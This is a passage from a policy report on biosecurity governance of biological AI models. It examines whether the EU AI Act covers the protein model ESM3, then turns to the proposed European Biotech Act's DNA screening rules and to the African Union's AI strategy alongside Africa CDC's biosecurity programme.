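| Version | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Against 10²³ (general-purpose) | Against 10²⁵ (presumed systemic risk) |
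|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3-open | 1.4 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ | about 37 times below | about 3,700 times below |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | 2.47 × 10²² | about 4 times below | about 400 times below |
| Large | 98.5 billion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | about 11 times above | about 9 times below |

Only the large version of ESM3 exceeds the EU compute threshold. It would also have exceeded the repealed US reporting threshold for biological models, which had no language requirement. None of the three versions comes close to the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

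Qureshi and colleagues attribute the figure of 1.07 × 10²⁴ to the smallest version, and so conclude that every version of ESM3 passes the compute test. The developers' figures show this is a mistake. With 1.4 billion parameters and about 320 billion units of training data, the formula used earlier for the DNA model also gives about 2.7 × 10²¹. The mistake matters because Qureshi and colleagues base their risk analysis on the version that anyone can download, which is well below the test's threshold. The developers kept the version that exceeds the threshold on their own servers.

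An earlier Commission working paper proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The medium version would have met that part of the test, but ESM3-open would still have fallen below the threshold.

### The language test

The second part of the test is whether the model can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The Commission favours language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. ESM3 produces amino-acid sequences, atomic coordinates and keywords for a protein's function.

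ESM3 accepts function keywords as input and can also predict them, so Qureshi and colleagues go slightly too far in saying that it takes no human language as input at any stage. But choosing technical terms from a fixed list is very different from writing text, and the Commission is unlikely to treat it as generating language.

*Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) argues that ESM3-large could pass anyway. The guidelines do not say that the language must be human, and the paper regards protein sequences as a language in which different combinations of amino acids carry different meanings. EvolutionaryScale also calls ESM3 a language model. However, the Commission's explanation refers to speech and communication, which suggests human language. The guidelines also list a chess-playing model as an example that is not general-purpose. A chess game can be written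 as a string of symbols with strict rules, so if protein sequences count as language, chess moves would seem to count too.

The same list of examples includes models of weather patterns or physical systems, and Qureshi and colleagues think this description closely matches ESM3. They also point out that a model that generates song lyrics may fail the test if it can do little else, and they infer that a model with no human language at all "plainly cannot" qualify. That does not follow, because the lyrics model would fail for having narrow abilities, and whether ESM3's abilities are narrow is the question in dispute.

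### What Annex XIII adds

Under point (d) of Annex XIII, as reproduced on the EU AI Act website, the Commission must consider "the specific type of inputs and outputs (e.g. biological sequences)" when deciding whether to designate a model as carrying systemic risk. This wording fits ESM3 exactly. The same point mentions state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality (kind of input or output), which suggests that the Commission could compare ESM3 with other protein models. ESM3 has a better claim to be among the most advanced in that comparison than in one with chatbots.

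But the Commission can use the annex only for a model that is already general-purpose. It can amend the annex, under the provision reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 52.4*, but that would not change the definition of a general-purpose model, which is the obstacle here.

Even if ESM3 met that definition, its provider would not have to test for biological risk unless the Commission also found the model equivalent to the most advanced ones. Without that finding, the provider of ESM3-open would need little more than a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

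### The best case that the Act applies

The argument that the Act covers ESM3 is stronger if it starts from the Act's own text rather than the guidelines. The definition in Article 3(63) requires a model to be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but does not mention human language. ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict a protein's structure, find a sequence to fit a given structure and predict what a protein does. Other software can use the results in drug discovery or industrial chemistry.

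Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, offers further support. Under it, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means learning without human labels. ESM3 largely learned this way, by predicting hidden parts of proteins, and all three versions have more than a billion parameters. The argument is weaker for ESM3-open, because the Commission associates billion-parameter models with about 10²³ FLOP of training compute, far more than ESM3-open used.

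Paragraph 20 of the guidelines also allows a model that fails the indicative test to count, exceptionally, as general-purpose if it meets the Act's definition. Hopkins relies on this exception. She argues that ESM3-large stores biological knowledge and reasons across several aspects of proteins, much as the Commission says language models do in general. She adds that biological models work well in combination, with one model's output serving as another's input. This last point does not show that ESM3-large is general-purpose, since many narrow programs can form part of a larger system without becoming general.

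The disagreement is about whether a model can be general within a single field, which the Act leaves unclear. Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development, which suggests that the Act's drafters would have wanted to cover a dangerous biological model. But the examples of flexible models in Recital 99 produce text, audio, images or video, while all of ESM3's tasks concern proteins. The reference to biological sequences in Annex XIII does not resolve the question either, because a chatbot can also read and write them.

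The Court of Justice could accept the broader reading, at least for ESM3-large. Until it does, a provider can cite the Commission's own guidelines as a reason to think the Act does not apply. The Commission would then struggle to show that the provider had been negligent, so a fine is unlikely.

Almost six months after Hopkins's article, the European Commission had not changed its public explanation of the test. In late April 2026, its FAQ on the guidelines repeated the language criterion and allowed for exceptions in both directions, but did not mention biological models.

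### Reasons to leave scientific models out

Models like ESM3 already have medical uses. EvolutionaryScale reports that BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted an earlier ESM model to study the coronavirus, and that it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Other teams have used ESM models to improve antibodies and to predict the effects of genetic mutations on patients. Many of these researchers use open weights, so a rule that discouraged open release could slow their work while preventing few attacks.

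A test based on language is also easy to apply. Most developers will know whether their model writes text, but a laboratory could argue at length over whether its model is general enough within biology. Technology's Legal Edge notes that "significant generality" remains undefined even in the guidelines. Under a broad reading, the Act might therefore cover models of weather, materials or crops that have nothing to do with weapons.

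Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties, and that the research exemption protects academic work. The first point is persuasive because the Commission could reserve designation for a few models with dangerous capabilities. The second is less persuasive because a university that published its model for commercial use might not qualify for the exemption.

EvolutionaryScale's conduct supports arguments both for and against regulation. The company filtered its data, tested the effect and consulted outsiders though no law required it, which suggests that a careful developer may not need regulation. But it also chose its own reviewers and decided for itself what was safe enough. A less careful company could release a similar model without taking any of these steps.

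### How the Commission or legislators could close the gap

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which could be combined. The quickest is for the Commission to treat ESM3 as general-purpose under a broader reading of Article 3(63) and then designate it as carrying systemic risk. This needs no new law, but the provider could challenge the decision in court, and the evidence of danger is limited. Hopkins also warns that deciding model by model could produce inconsistent results and miss models that nobody brings to the AI Office's attention.

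The second remedy is to revise the guidelines. The Commission could drop the language requirement, make an exception to it, or add a test for models that perform many tasks within one specialised field. Hopkins also prefers general guidance, which would let developers know whether the Act covers a model before they release it. But the guidelines only interpret the Act, so a revision could not extend the law beyond what the definition allows.

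The third remedy would remove that limit by amending Article 51 to let the Commission designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, general-purpose or not. This is the soundest of the four remedies, because a biological model's danger does not depend on how many unrelated tasks it can perform. It would also be the slowest, because the amendment would have to go through the full legislative process.

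The fourth option is to use other EU laws. The Union controls exports of some biotechnology with military uses, but its list does not include the weights of biological AI models. Adding them could restrict transfers abroad, but not misuse inside the Union. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest putting rules for these models in the proposed European Biotech Act.

Qureshi and colleagues would combine designation with new guidelines. If the Commission does this, it should consider capabilities before compute, because a freely available model may need little compute, as ESM3-open did. Designation would miss most people who adapt ESM3, since the existing guidelines count them as providers only if their work uses more than a third of the original training compute. ESM3 is probably old enough to qualify for the later compliance deadline of August 2027.

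## The proposed European Biotech Act

No EU law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what they are making or who is ordering it, as Euronews (2026) noted in June. The European Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025, would require these checks across the Union. It would also provide public support for AI in medicine. Its biosecurity rules cover sellers of DNA and related equipment but place no duty on developers of AI models, so the gap in the AI Act that may leave ESM3 uncovered would remain.

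### Why a law to promote biotechnology covers biosecurity

Baker McKenzie's *EU Biotech Act unveiled* (2025) describes the proposed act as having 67 articles and three annexes, meant to turn Europe into a "Biotech Powerhouse". Most of the act concerns money, permits and clinical trials. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reports that health biotechnology attracted about €219 billion of venture capital in the United States between 2015 and June 2025, against €25 billion in the EU. The proposed remedies include an investment scheme with the European Investment Bank, faster approval of clinical trials and an extra year of patent-like protection for some medicines.

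The Commission justifies adding rules on misuse by arguing that advances in synthetic biology and genome editing, combined with AI, make misuse "faster, cheaper, and more accessible". It also argues that countries have different screening rules or none, which raises costs for companies and puts careful sellers at a disadvantage.

The commercial reason matters legally because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Union cannot pass a law simply because it would help prevent attacks. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonise national rules to make the single market work better, and the Commission relies on that article, along with others on public health and industry. The Court of Justice enforces the article's limits, and in 2000 it annulled a directive on tobacco advertising that went beyond them. Screening rules seem less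 likely to be annulled, because suppliers ship DNA across borders and compete with suppliers that may skip the checks.

The two aims are also linked in practice, because a factory that helps the economy in normal times could make vaccines in an outbreak, whether natural or deliberate. In its submission on the Act, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, used vaccines and other medical countermeasures as its example of why Europe needs more capacity to manufacture biological products. The disadvantage of a combined law is that Parliament and the Council have to negotiate the screening rules alongside clinical trials, food safety and intellectual property, and a dispute over any of these could delay the whole text.

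### A proposal without an impact assessment

The Commission usually publishes an impact assessment with a major proposal, comparing the options and estimating their costs. For the Biotech Act, it said the matter was too politically urgent for one and promised an analytical document with a cost-benefit analysis instead. The European Commission's *Subsidiarity Grid* (2025), the staff document that accompanied the proposal, is the kind of document that explains why the Union should act rather than its member states. Lawmakers therefore began work without an official estimate of what screening would cost a small supplier or how much risk it would remove.

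RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares voluntary guidance, funding conditions and a mandatory EU-wide rule. Suppliers that screen pay the full cost while society gets the benefit, so even those that see the value of screening may be reluctant to invest in it. RAND adds that this uneven system becomes more fragile as AI makes genetic sequences easier to design. Sentinel Bio, which commissioned the study, wants much wider screening, so figures from the Commission would still be useful.

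The Commission received 222 contributions to a call for evidence in mid-2025, about half of them from companies and business associations, and 359 to a later public consultation. Research institutions and non-governmental organisations said that compliance with voluntary screening was inconsistent, and public authorities reported gaps in cooperation between countries. These responses support a common rule but do not show how strict it should be.

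### What sellers would have to do

The biosecurity chapter applies to "biotechnology products of concern", which the Commission describes as a limited set of products with significant potential for misuse. An annex lists these products, which include synthetic DNA and RNA, according to Euronews. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* also lists benchtop machines.

Sellers would have to screen transactions, report suspicious ones and keep records. The EU already has a similar system for chemicals that people could use to make explosives. A 2019 regulation requires companies that sell those chemicals to report a suspicious transaction to the national authorities within 24 hours. Screening DNA is harder because the seller has to judge the sequence as well as the customer.

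Benchtop machines need a different kind of check because the owner can print many sequences after a single purchase. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* describes 2023 US guidance that recommends restricting each machine to authorised staff, keeping records of what it prints and protecting it against tampering. The European rules would be much less effective if they applied only at sale.

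In its summary of the chapter, the Commission promises "enforcement mechanisms to ensure compliance" but does not name an enforcer or a maximum fine. National authorities usually enforce EU rules on the sale of products, and each member state then normally sets its own penalties, which EU law requires to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are unusual in letting the Commission fine companies directly. National enforcement would allow inspectors to visit local suppliers and work with the police. However, a supplier could face frequent inspections in one country and almost none in another, which would bring back some of the unevenness the Biotech Act is supposed to remove.

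### AI as a tool and as a source of risk

The chapter on AI presents the technology as a way to develop and manufacture medicines faster. It encourages an "AI-first" policy, under which organisations consider AI as a possible solution when they make strategic decisions. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the Union, would write guidance on using AI at each stage of a medicine's life, from development to monitoring after approval, and further guidance on AI in the approval process. Both would cover general-purpose AI models, but neither would be binding or address misuse.

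The Commission could also designate two kinds of AI project as "high-impact" strategic projects. "Testing environments" would combine laboratories, pilot production lines and computing so that developers could try out treatments designed with AI. "Data quality accelerators" would help hospitals and other lawful data holders prepare their data for training AI models, since records made for diagnosis often lack the necessary labels or use incompatible standards. High-impact projects would normally get permit decisions within eight months and could receive special consideration for EU funding. Separately, small companies and research organisations would get help accessing computing power.

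A team building a biological AI model could therefore use the Act to obtain better data, more computing power and a place to test its designs. None of the measures the Commission describes would require the team to test the model for dangerous capabilities, report it to an authority or check who uses it. The Commission names the AI Act as the existing law that deals with biological risks from AI models. Leaving those risks to the AI Act is reasonable for chatbots, but not for models like ESM3.

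White & Case reports that under the proposal, an Advisory Group on Biosecurity would monitor the risks from AI models. Its advice could prompt new legislation but would not bind developers. The group could matter because the Commission plans to evaluate the Act only five years after it starts to apply, and AI models are likely to change a great deal in that time.

Projects that help prevent or limit misuse, or contribute to a planned "EU Biothreat Radar", could receive the same high-impact status as the AI testing environments. National governments could count some of their spending on these projects towards their defence targets.

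### A market rule and a funding condition

The Biotech Act would regulate the sale of DNA, whereas the American policy of November 2026 attaches conditions to federal research money. In the earlier example, a company funded only by investors could buy a gene in the United States from a supplier that does no screening. In the EU, the supplier would have the same duties whether it sold to that company or to a university. An EU regulation would also be harder to undo than a policy that depends on the president. The American approach has the advantage of speed, because the White House could adopt its policy without a vote in Congress, while the European rules have no effect until Parliament and the Council agree on them.

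### Progress in Parliament and the Council

Before the Commission made its proposal, Parliament and the member states had both asked for measures to help the industry. In July 2025 Parliament recommended clear rules that would allow fast and efficient uptake of biotechnology, and in September the member states called for simpler, less fragmented ones. These requests do not show what either thinks of the chapter on misuse.

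The Act was still a proposal in early December 2026. In April, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) listed it as awaiting further steps in Parliament. The Council agreement of 16 June was on a companion directive about genetically modified micro-organisms and organ processing, not on the screening rules. According to the National Law Review's *Council of the EU Agrees on Mandate on Measures to Advance Biotechnology* (2026), the Council wants to limit the first consent to sell such a micro-organism to ten years, whereas the Commission had proposed no time limit.

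The Council also replaced the term "low-risk" for some of these micro-organisms, to avoid implying that all the others were high-risk (The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul*). Parliament had not yet settled its position on the directive. The reported details of the Council's June position do not cover DNA orders, biological AI models or the data used to train them.

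Parliament and the Council can still add rules on AI models to the Biotech Act while they negotiate it. Such rules could also go into a second Biotech Act, on industrial biotechnology, which the Commission planned to propose in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Spanish industry association AseBio.

### Objections from industry, researchers and biosecurity groups

Much of the industry supports the proposal's main aim. AseBio welcomed its foundations, citing faster progress from research to market. DNA suppliers are sceptical of claims that their existing checks are weak. Science|Business' *EU urged to consider DNA order screening to prevent an engineered pandemic* describes a test by a Massachusetts Institute of Technology team, which said it had easily evaded screening and obtained fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The suppliers called the test flawed.

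Regular tests by a public authority would settle this better than one contested experiment. They would also protect suppliers that screen well, because a competitor could not win customers by claiming to screen while doing little. The American policy gives NIST this task, and the European rules will be hard to enforce without something similar.

Cost is a more serious concern for small suppliers because they spread the price of software and trained staff over fewer orders. A common rule would not make screening cheaper. Public screening software or a simpler process for small firms would help. Exempting them would be a mistake, since an attacker could then choose an exempt supplier.

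Researchers have reason to worry about delays, especially in vaccine laboratories, whose legitimate orders are among the most likely to be flagged. Research institutions told the Commission that biosecurity governance was already fragmented and complex. A single set of rules could simplify purchasing for laboratories that buy from several countries, especially if suppliers accepted each other's customer checks. It would add paperwork for laboratories whose suppliers currently do no checks.

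Pour Demain, a think tank that called for EU screening standards before the Commission made its proposal, argues that such standards would help keep Europe at the forefront of science and biosecurity. That depends on how well the screening works. Reliable screening could attract customers who want a trustworthy supplier, but they could go elsewhere if it is slow or inconsistent.

For people concerned about AI, the main weakness is that the biosecurity rules apply only once someone places an order. Euronews reported on a letter calling for tools, such as audit logs, that would let data providers verify their users and trace misuse. The Commission's data plans aim mainly to make data more useful for AI. The danger is probably limited, because much of the data would be patients' health records, which a separate EU health data law protects. A collection of detailed data on viruses would be more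 dangerous, and lawmakers could require a biosecurity review before an accelerator worked on one.

Extending the Act to biological AI models would require more than adding them to the list of products of concern. The duties for those products depend on a seller who can examine an order and refuse it. When a model's weights are openly available, there may be no customer to check or transaction to report, so rules for such models would have to apply before release, for example by requiring tests for a small set of dangerous capabilities.

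Qureshi and colleagues favour including biological models in the Biotech Act. One argument for doing so is that the text is already before Parliament and the Council. But there is little agreement on which capabilities to test for, and a long dispute could delay the screening rules. It would be better to adopt those rules first, give the Advisory Group a deadline for recommending which models need testing, and then amend the AI Act to make the tests compulsory.

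## The African Union's AI strategy and Africa CDC's biosecurity work

Unlike the European Union, the African Union (AU) has no general power to bind companies. Its Continental AI Strategy gives member states advice on AI but does not mention biological weapons. The AU's public health agency, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), runs a biosecurity programme that has recently begun to cover AI. Neither the strategy nor the programme creates duties for a company or laboratory until a member state passes a law.

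### The Continental AI Strategy

Representatives of the African Union's member states adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra, Ghana, in July 2024. The strategy is mainly a plan for development. It calls on governments to use AI in farming, health care, education and adapting to climate change, with priority for African problems and African-made solutions. Its fifteen areas of action include writing rules for AI, training people, attracting investment and giving Africa more influence over global AI governance. In health, it recommends AI tools for infectious diseases and for the care of mothers and children, and suggests that countries may need rules for approving AI as a medical device.

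The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, 2025 and 2026, the AU and its members were to set up governance bodies, write national AI strategies, raise money and train staff. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start in 2028. By this timetable, the preparatory work should be nearly complete in December 2026.

The strategy's section on safety and security is mostly about hacking, false information and war. It lists three kinds of harm from generative AI: digital, such as cyberattacks, fraud and illegal surveillance; political, such as fake media that erode trust in government; and physical, as AI becomes part of critical infrastructure and military systems. The strategy also warns that a military AI system could wrongly predict a conflict and lead each side to respond to the other's preparations. It proposes an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security, a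 centre of excellence to analyse AI risks, an annual conference, and stronger national cybersecurity.

No part of the AU's AI strategy mentions biosecurity or biological weapons. It mentions pandemics only as a problem that AI could help to solve. NTI's *Risky Business* had criticised an earlier draft for the same omission and recommended that the AU cover biological risks in both its AI strategy and its biosecurity policies. Of the 141 countries of the Global South that NTI assessed, 27% had a national AI strategy, and none of those strategies addressed biosecurity either.

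The omission does not show that the AU opposes rules on biological AI models, and some of the strategy's proposals could cover such models. The most relevant proposal is for a regional AI Ethics Board, independent of governments and developers. It would review applications from research groups wanting to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" that could significantly affect African societies. The board could examine a project before training began, whereas the American research policy of July 2026 generally applies only when someone wants to make or modify an agent in the laboratory. The strategy leaves open who would have to apply, whether the board could refuse, and whether a biological model, which is usually small, would count as large-scale.

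### Data and computing power

The AU's main concern about data is that African developers have too little. According to the strategy, most data held by African governments and companies is inaccessible, while a handful of companies hold most of the data on the African population. The AU therefore wants governments to make non-personal data easier to share for AI, build regional data pools and encourage the flow of data between member states.

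Under the African Union's AI strategy, governments are to work within the AU Data Policy Framework, a separate set of principles and recommendations for national data systems. The strategy describes the framework as a guide to collecting and sharing data while respecting people's privacy. It also calls for a regional instrument on sharing data across borders for AI.

This approach could conflict with proposals to restrict sensitive biological data. A virus's genome does not identify a person, so a rule that protected only personal data would not restrict sharing it. The strategy also directs governments to address "data classification", which could include a category for dangerous pathogens. But the strategy has no instructions on pathogen data, so member states would have to decide for themselves.

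Computing power is also scarce. Africa has about 15% of the world's people but had only 1.8% of its large data centres in 2023, and the strategy estimates that the continent meets about 10% of its own demand for data-centre capacity. Universities and research institutes in most African countries lack powerful graphics processors. Researchers could use computers abroad, but limited bandwidth and rules that keep data in the country make this difficult.

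A compute threshold like the American or European ones would therefore affect few African developers at present, and it would not cover small biological models such as ESM3-open. An African government that wanted to regulate such models would do better to base its rules on what the models can do.

### Africa CDC's biosecurity programme

Africa CDC launched its Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative in 2019, according to Masuku's *Africa CDC Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative* (2025). After consulting each region, it adopted a strategy for 2021 to 2025. The initiative's first objectives included a continental legal framework and groups of technical experts to support it. According to the Global Partnership's *Simba driving force to advance continental biosafety and biosecurity*, Africa CDC wanted a regional approach because 99% of member states had no mechanism for overseeing dual-use research,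 which has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone cause harm. The Global Partnership is a G7-led group that works against weapons of mass destruction. Canada's foreign ministry and NTI helped Africa CDC set up the initiative.

The programme now has five regional working groups and several regional centres of excellence. *Africa CDC Unveils New Biosafety and Biosecurity Strategy to Strengthen Health Security* (Ngailo, 2026) reports that it has trained and certified more than 650 professionals since 2022. Ngailo writes for the African Society for Laboratory Medicine (ASLM), which helps run the programme. Another ASLM article reports that about 500 people were trained and fewer than half passed the certification. The two totals may come from different dates, but the pass rate suggests that the higher figure includes people who were trained but not certified.

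The model legal framework is a template that member states can adapt into their own laws on biosafety and biosecurity, a process called domestication. *Domestication of the African regional biosafety and biosecurity legislative framework*, by Mutesi, Maruta and colleagues, draws lessons from the first four countries to try it: Zambia, Botswana, Lesotho and Sierra Leone. Burkina Faso followed, and Zimbabwe became the sixth in April 2025, according to ASLM's *Zimbabwe Joins Continental Effort to Strengthen Biosafety and Biosecurity Legal Frameworks* (2025). Countries that have started the process have not necessarily passed a law. Zimbabwe, for example, began with a workshop, and the text still has to go through the country's legislative procedure.

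A template has an advantage over a treaty because one country can use it without waiting for others. It can also help neighbours adopt similar rules, which matters because laboratories and outbreaks in one country affect the other. While Africa CDC was preparing its next strategy, Raji Tajudeen, a senior official at the agency, said that a single incident, accidental or deliberate, could reach several countries within days, according to ASLM's *Africa Charts New Biosafety and Biosecurity Strategy to Tackle Cross-Border Threats*.

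National laws may need updating for AI because an AI model supplies information rather than a physical pathogen. In a set of principles, the Global Partnership's *Engaging Public Representatives in Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* recommends Africa CDC's framework as a guide for legislation. It also calls for governments to prosecute the misuse of biological "information or expertise" as well as of agents and equipment. Such a law could apply to someone who used a chatbot's advice to prepare an attack, but it would not require the developer to test the chatbot.

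### Pathogen genomics and AI in health

Africa CDC is also building the continent's capacity to sequence and analyse pathogen genomes. Its Africa Pathogen Genomics Initiative has expanded a network of sequencing laboratories and data systems. The initiative's second phase is meant to turn an emergency effort into permanent public health capacity, according to Standley, Breugelmans and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence for health security in Africa*. In May 2026 the agency added an advisory group on genomics. According to allAfrica's *Africa CDC Launches the African Strategic Advisory Group On Genomics*, the group's task is to help ensure that genomics serves the public good under African leadership and that African countries receive a fair share of the benefits. The same concern about sharing benefits fairly shapes African positions in international talks on pathogen data.

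Africa CDC's Event-Based Surveillance system already uses machine learning to search public health data for signs of an outbreak. In Nigeria, a genomics centre at Redeemer's University helps lead Sentinel, a project that combines several streams of data to give early warning of epidemics. H3ABioNet, a bioinformatics network with 28 partners in 16 African countries, supports the computing needed to detect pathogens and forecast their spread. Standley and colleagues think adding AI to the genomics initiative could help laboratories identify a new threat faster and trace its origin.

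These programmes also produce the kind of data developers use to train biological AI models. A collection of sequences from dangerous viruses could help a vaccine team, but it could also restore abilities that Evo 2's developers tried to leave out. Africa's growing genomics capacity therefore gives its governments a practical interest in any future rules on biological training data, even if their countries host few large models.

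### Where the two programmes meet

So far, the African Union has connected AI and biosecurity mainly through its health work. Africa CDC unveiled its biosecurity strategy for 2026 to 2030 at a conference in Kuala Lumpur in 2026. Ngailo reports that it has seven priority areas, including laws and regulation, laboratory systems, innovation and sustainable financing. It also addresses AI, advances in biotechnology and "cyber-biosecurity", which concerns digital threats to biological data and laboratory systems. The announcement describes no duties for AI developers.

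ASLM reports that Africa CDC has added AI and cybersecurity to its certification programme for biosafety and biosecurity professionals. This could help a laboratory's safety officer recognise when a researcher is using AI to design an experiment that needs review, though it would be less useful in a country that has no institution to carry out the review.

The AI strategy has no similar link to Africa CDC. The AU Commission's infrastructure and energy department led the drafting. The acknowledgements list contributors from the AU's police cooperation body and its counter-terrorism centre, but they list nobody as representing Africa CDC. Although the agency may have been consulted in other ways, the list is consistent with the strategy's content, which covers cyberattacks in some detail and leaves out biological risks.

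Participants at a 2024 workshop in Addis Ababa proposed connecting AI and biosecurity policy more directly through an AU committee on the use of AI in vaccine development. The committee would write a regulatory framework within six months to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. The Brown University Pandemic Center's *Chair's Summary Biosecurity Game Changers Workshop Addis Ababa 2024* (2024) records the proposal, which is not AU policy. Six months would have been very little time to agree on rules for 55 countries.

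The 2027 review of the AI strategy is the next scheduled opportunity to connect the two programmes. The AU could do this without a new treaty or institution, for example by asking the planned centre of excellence on AI safety to work with Africa CDC on biological models.

### How continental policy becomes national law

The AI strategy leaves member states with the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning it into national policy or law. They can write a national strategy, pass a new law, amend an existing one or do nothing. The AU can also draft a treaty, but this can take many years.

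African Union conventions can take years to enter into force. The AU adopted its Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, known as the Malabo Convention, in 2014. The convention, which covers electronic commerce, data protection and cybercrime, needed 15 ratifications to take effect. Mauritania supplied the fifteenth in May 2023 (Data Protection Africa, 2023), and the convention entered into force on 8 June that year.

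After signing the convention, a country must ratify it and deposit the ratification with the AU before it is bound. A status list from the African Union (2024) shows that, as of July 2024, Algeria had not signed and Benin, which signed in January 2015, had not ratified. Cape Verde ratified in November 2020 but did not deposit its ratification until February 2022.

Youth Democracy Cohort (2026), a network that campaigns for ratification, counts 20 parties among the 55 member states. That is five more than in May 2023. At this rate, the remaining 35 states would take about two more decades to ratify. In October 2025 the vice-chair of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights urged governments to act sooner (allAfrica's *Gambia*).

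By then the text may be badly out of date. Diallo, in *Entry into Force of the Malabo Convention*, argues that the convention already needs continual updating to keep pace with technology. A treaty on AI and biology would become outdated even faster, because model capabilities can change considerably within a year.

The number of ratifications understates how much national law exists. Many African states have passed their own cybercrime and data protection laws without joining the convention, and according to the AI strategy, the number with a data protection law more than doubled in a decade. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, expect these laws to play a key role in regulating AI. Data protection laws could protect patients whose medical records a developer wanted to use for training, but they would be much less useful for controlling a model trained on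 virus sequences, which are not personal data.

National AI policies are less common and usually have less legal force. When the AU adopted its strategy, six countries had a stand-alone AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Rwanda's policy, published in 2023, aims to make the country "Africa's AI lab" and a leader in responsible AI. It is a plan for government action, so a company would not break the law merely by ignoring it.

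South Africa has a binding law, the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of 1993, that covers biological weapons and lets the government control goods and technology that could contribute to them. The act predates today's AI models and does not require developers to test them. Across the continent, 14 countries have biosecurity laws or regulations, and 10 have them for biosafety, according to SABC News' *Africa’s expanding laboratories outpace biosecurity safeguards* (2026).

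### The African case for wider access

Supporters of wider access argue that Africa's limited use of AI is itself a danger to health. The AI strategy lists the "AI divide" as a risk alongside bias and job losses, and warns that systems developed elsewhere "will not be fit for purpose in Africa". A model trained mainly on data from other regions may perform worse on African patients or overlook diseases common in Africa. Standley and colleagues note that developers too rarely seek local knowledge when they assemble training data.

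Africa had 180 public health emergencies in 2023, of which 90% involved infectious diseases. The 100 Days Mission is an international goal to produce a safe and effective vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new viral threat. AI could help by finding suitable targets on a virus, predicting how it might escape immunity and improving the design of clinical trials. Standley and colleagues describe a project that is looking for vaccine targets in two virus families, including the one that contains Lassa virus, which is endemic in West Africa.

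Securing these benefits takes more than access to models. Less than 40% of Africans regularly use the internet, compared with almost 70% of people worldwide. Laboratories also need reliable electricity, computers and people who can maintain the software. Standley and colleagues describe universities with good courses in digital skills but too little money and equipment for graduates to use those skills.

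Half of the paper's 18 authors work for the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development and is building its own AI platform, so they have an interest in wider use of such tools. But the authors also include an Africa CDC official and scientists from African institutions, and the AU's member states adopted a strategy with similar aims.

Supporters also want African institutions to help write the rules. The AI strategy attributes their limited role in global discussions partly to the cost of travelling to meetings in rich countries and a shortage of technical expertise. If foreign companies and agencies decide alone who counts as a legitimate user, they could exclude an African laboratory because they do not recognise its credentials. Carter and Olsen report in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that participants at a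 March 2026 workshop in Nairobi raised this problem.

Judith Omumbo of the Science for Africa Foundation hopes that better evidence will help African countries "lead, rather than follow" in health security, according to the Brown University Pandemic Center (2026). ReliefWeb reports that Africa CDC wants a data system, owned by African countries and regions, that sends health data from local communities to national and continental authorities in real time. This would give African researchers more control over the data they need to build their own models.

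### Weak oversight and the reply about priorities

The main argument against expanding access without more regulation is that laboratories are growing faster than the controls on them. The AHS Index (2026), an assessment of health security in 54 African countries, gives the continent an average score of 41.5 out of 100, up from 32.4 in 2021. The averages are lower for biosecurity (14.9), biosafety (18.2) and oversight of dual-use research of concern (1.9). These scores measure what countries have in place, not how likely an accident or attack is.

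Some of the growth also improves safety. SABC News reports that 76% of countries now have a national laboratory subject to outside quality checks, up from 58% in 2021. The share with a nationwide system for transporting specimens rose from 19% to 56%. The biosecurity score also rose from 6 in 2021, but Hayley Severance of NTI said progress was too slow for the increasingly sophisticated research now under way.

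An opinion piece in the Daily Maverick (2026) argues that AI adds to this problem by giving more people abilities that once belonged only to state weapons programmes, while existing governance systems are unprepared. The claim about AI goes further than the evidence, since the 2025 laboratory trial found at most a modest benefit for novices, though it tested older models. The claim about governance is easier to support, because a country without dual-use oversight might have no authority to review a researcher's plan to make a risky AI-designed virus, however good the design was.

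Both African and foreign experts make this argument. Omumbo, who wants African countries to lead, warned that the advances that help detect outbreaks also make it easier for dangerous materials to reach "the wrong hands". Anne-Mari Venter, who chairs the biosecurity working group for Southern Africa, said that progress and long-term investment are hard to sustain without suitable laws and accountability. A country could expand both access to AI and oversight of laboratories.

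One counterargument is that governments with limited money have more immediate threats to deal with. In The Standard's *This is Africa's turning point on health security*, Caroline Kisia reports that disease outbreaks rose from 153 in 2022–2023 to 242 in 2024, while outside health aid fell by an estimated 70% between 2021 and 2025. She wants governments to put disease surveillance first. Surveillance would also help in a deliberate attack, because health workers must detect an outbreak before anyone can investigate its cause.

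NTI gives another reason not to begin with African rules for AI developers. Most of the leading models come from richer countries, so NTI recommends that African and other governments press those countries to assess and regulate the models. An African government has little power to make an American company change how it trains a model. Foreign rules would still leave gaps, because local teams can adapt models with open weights.

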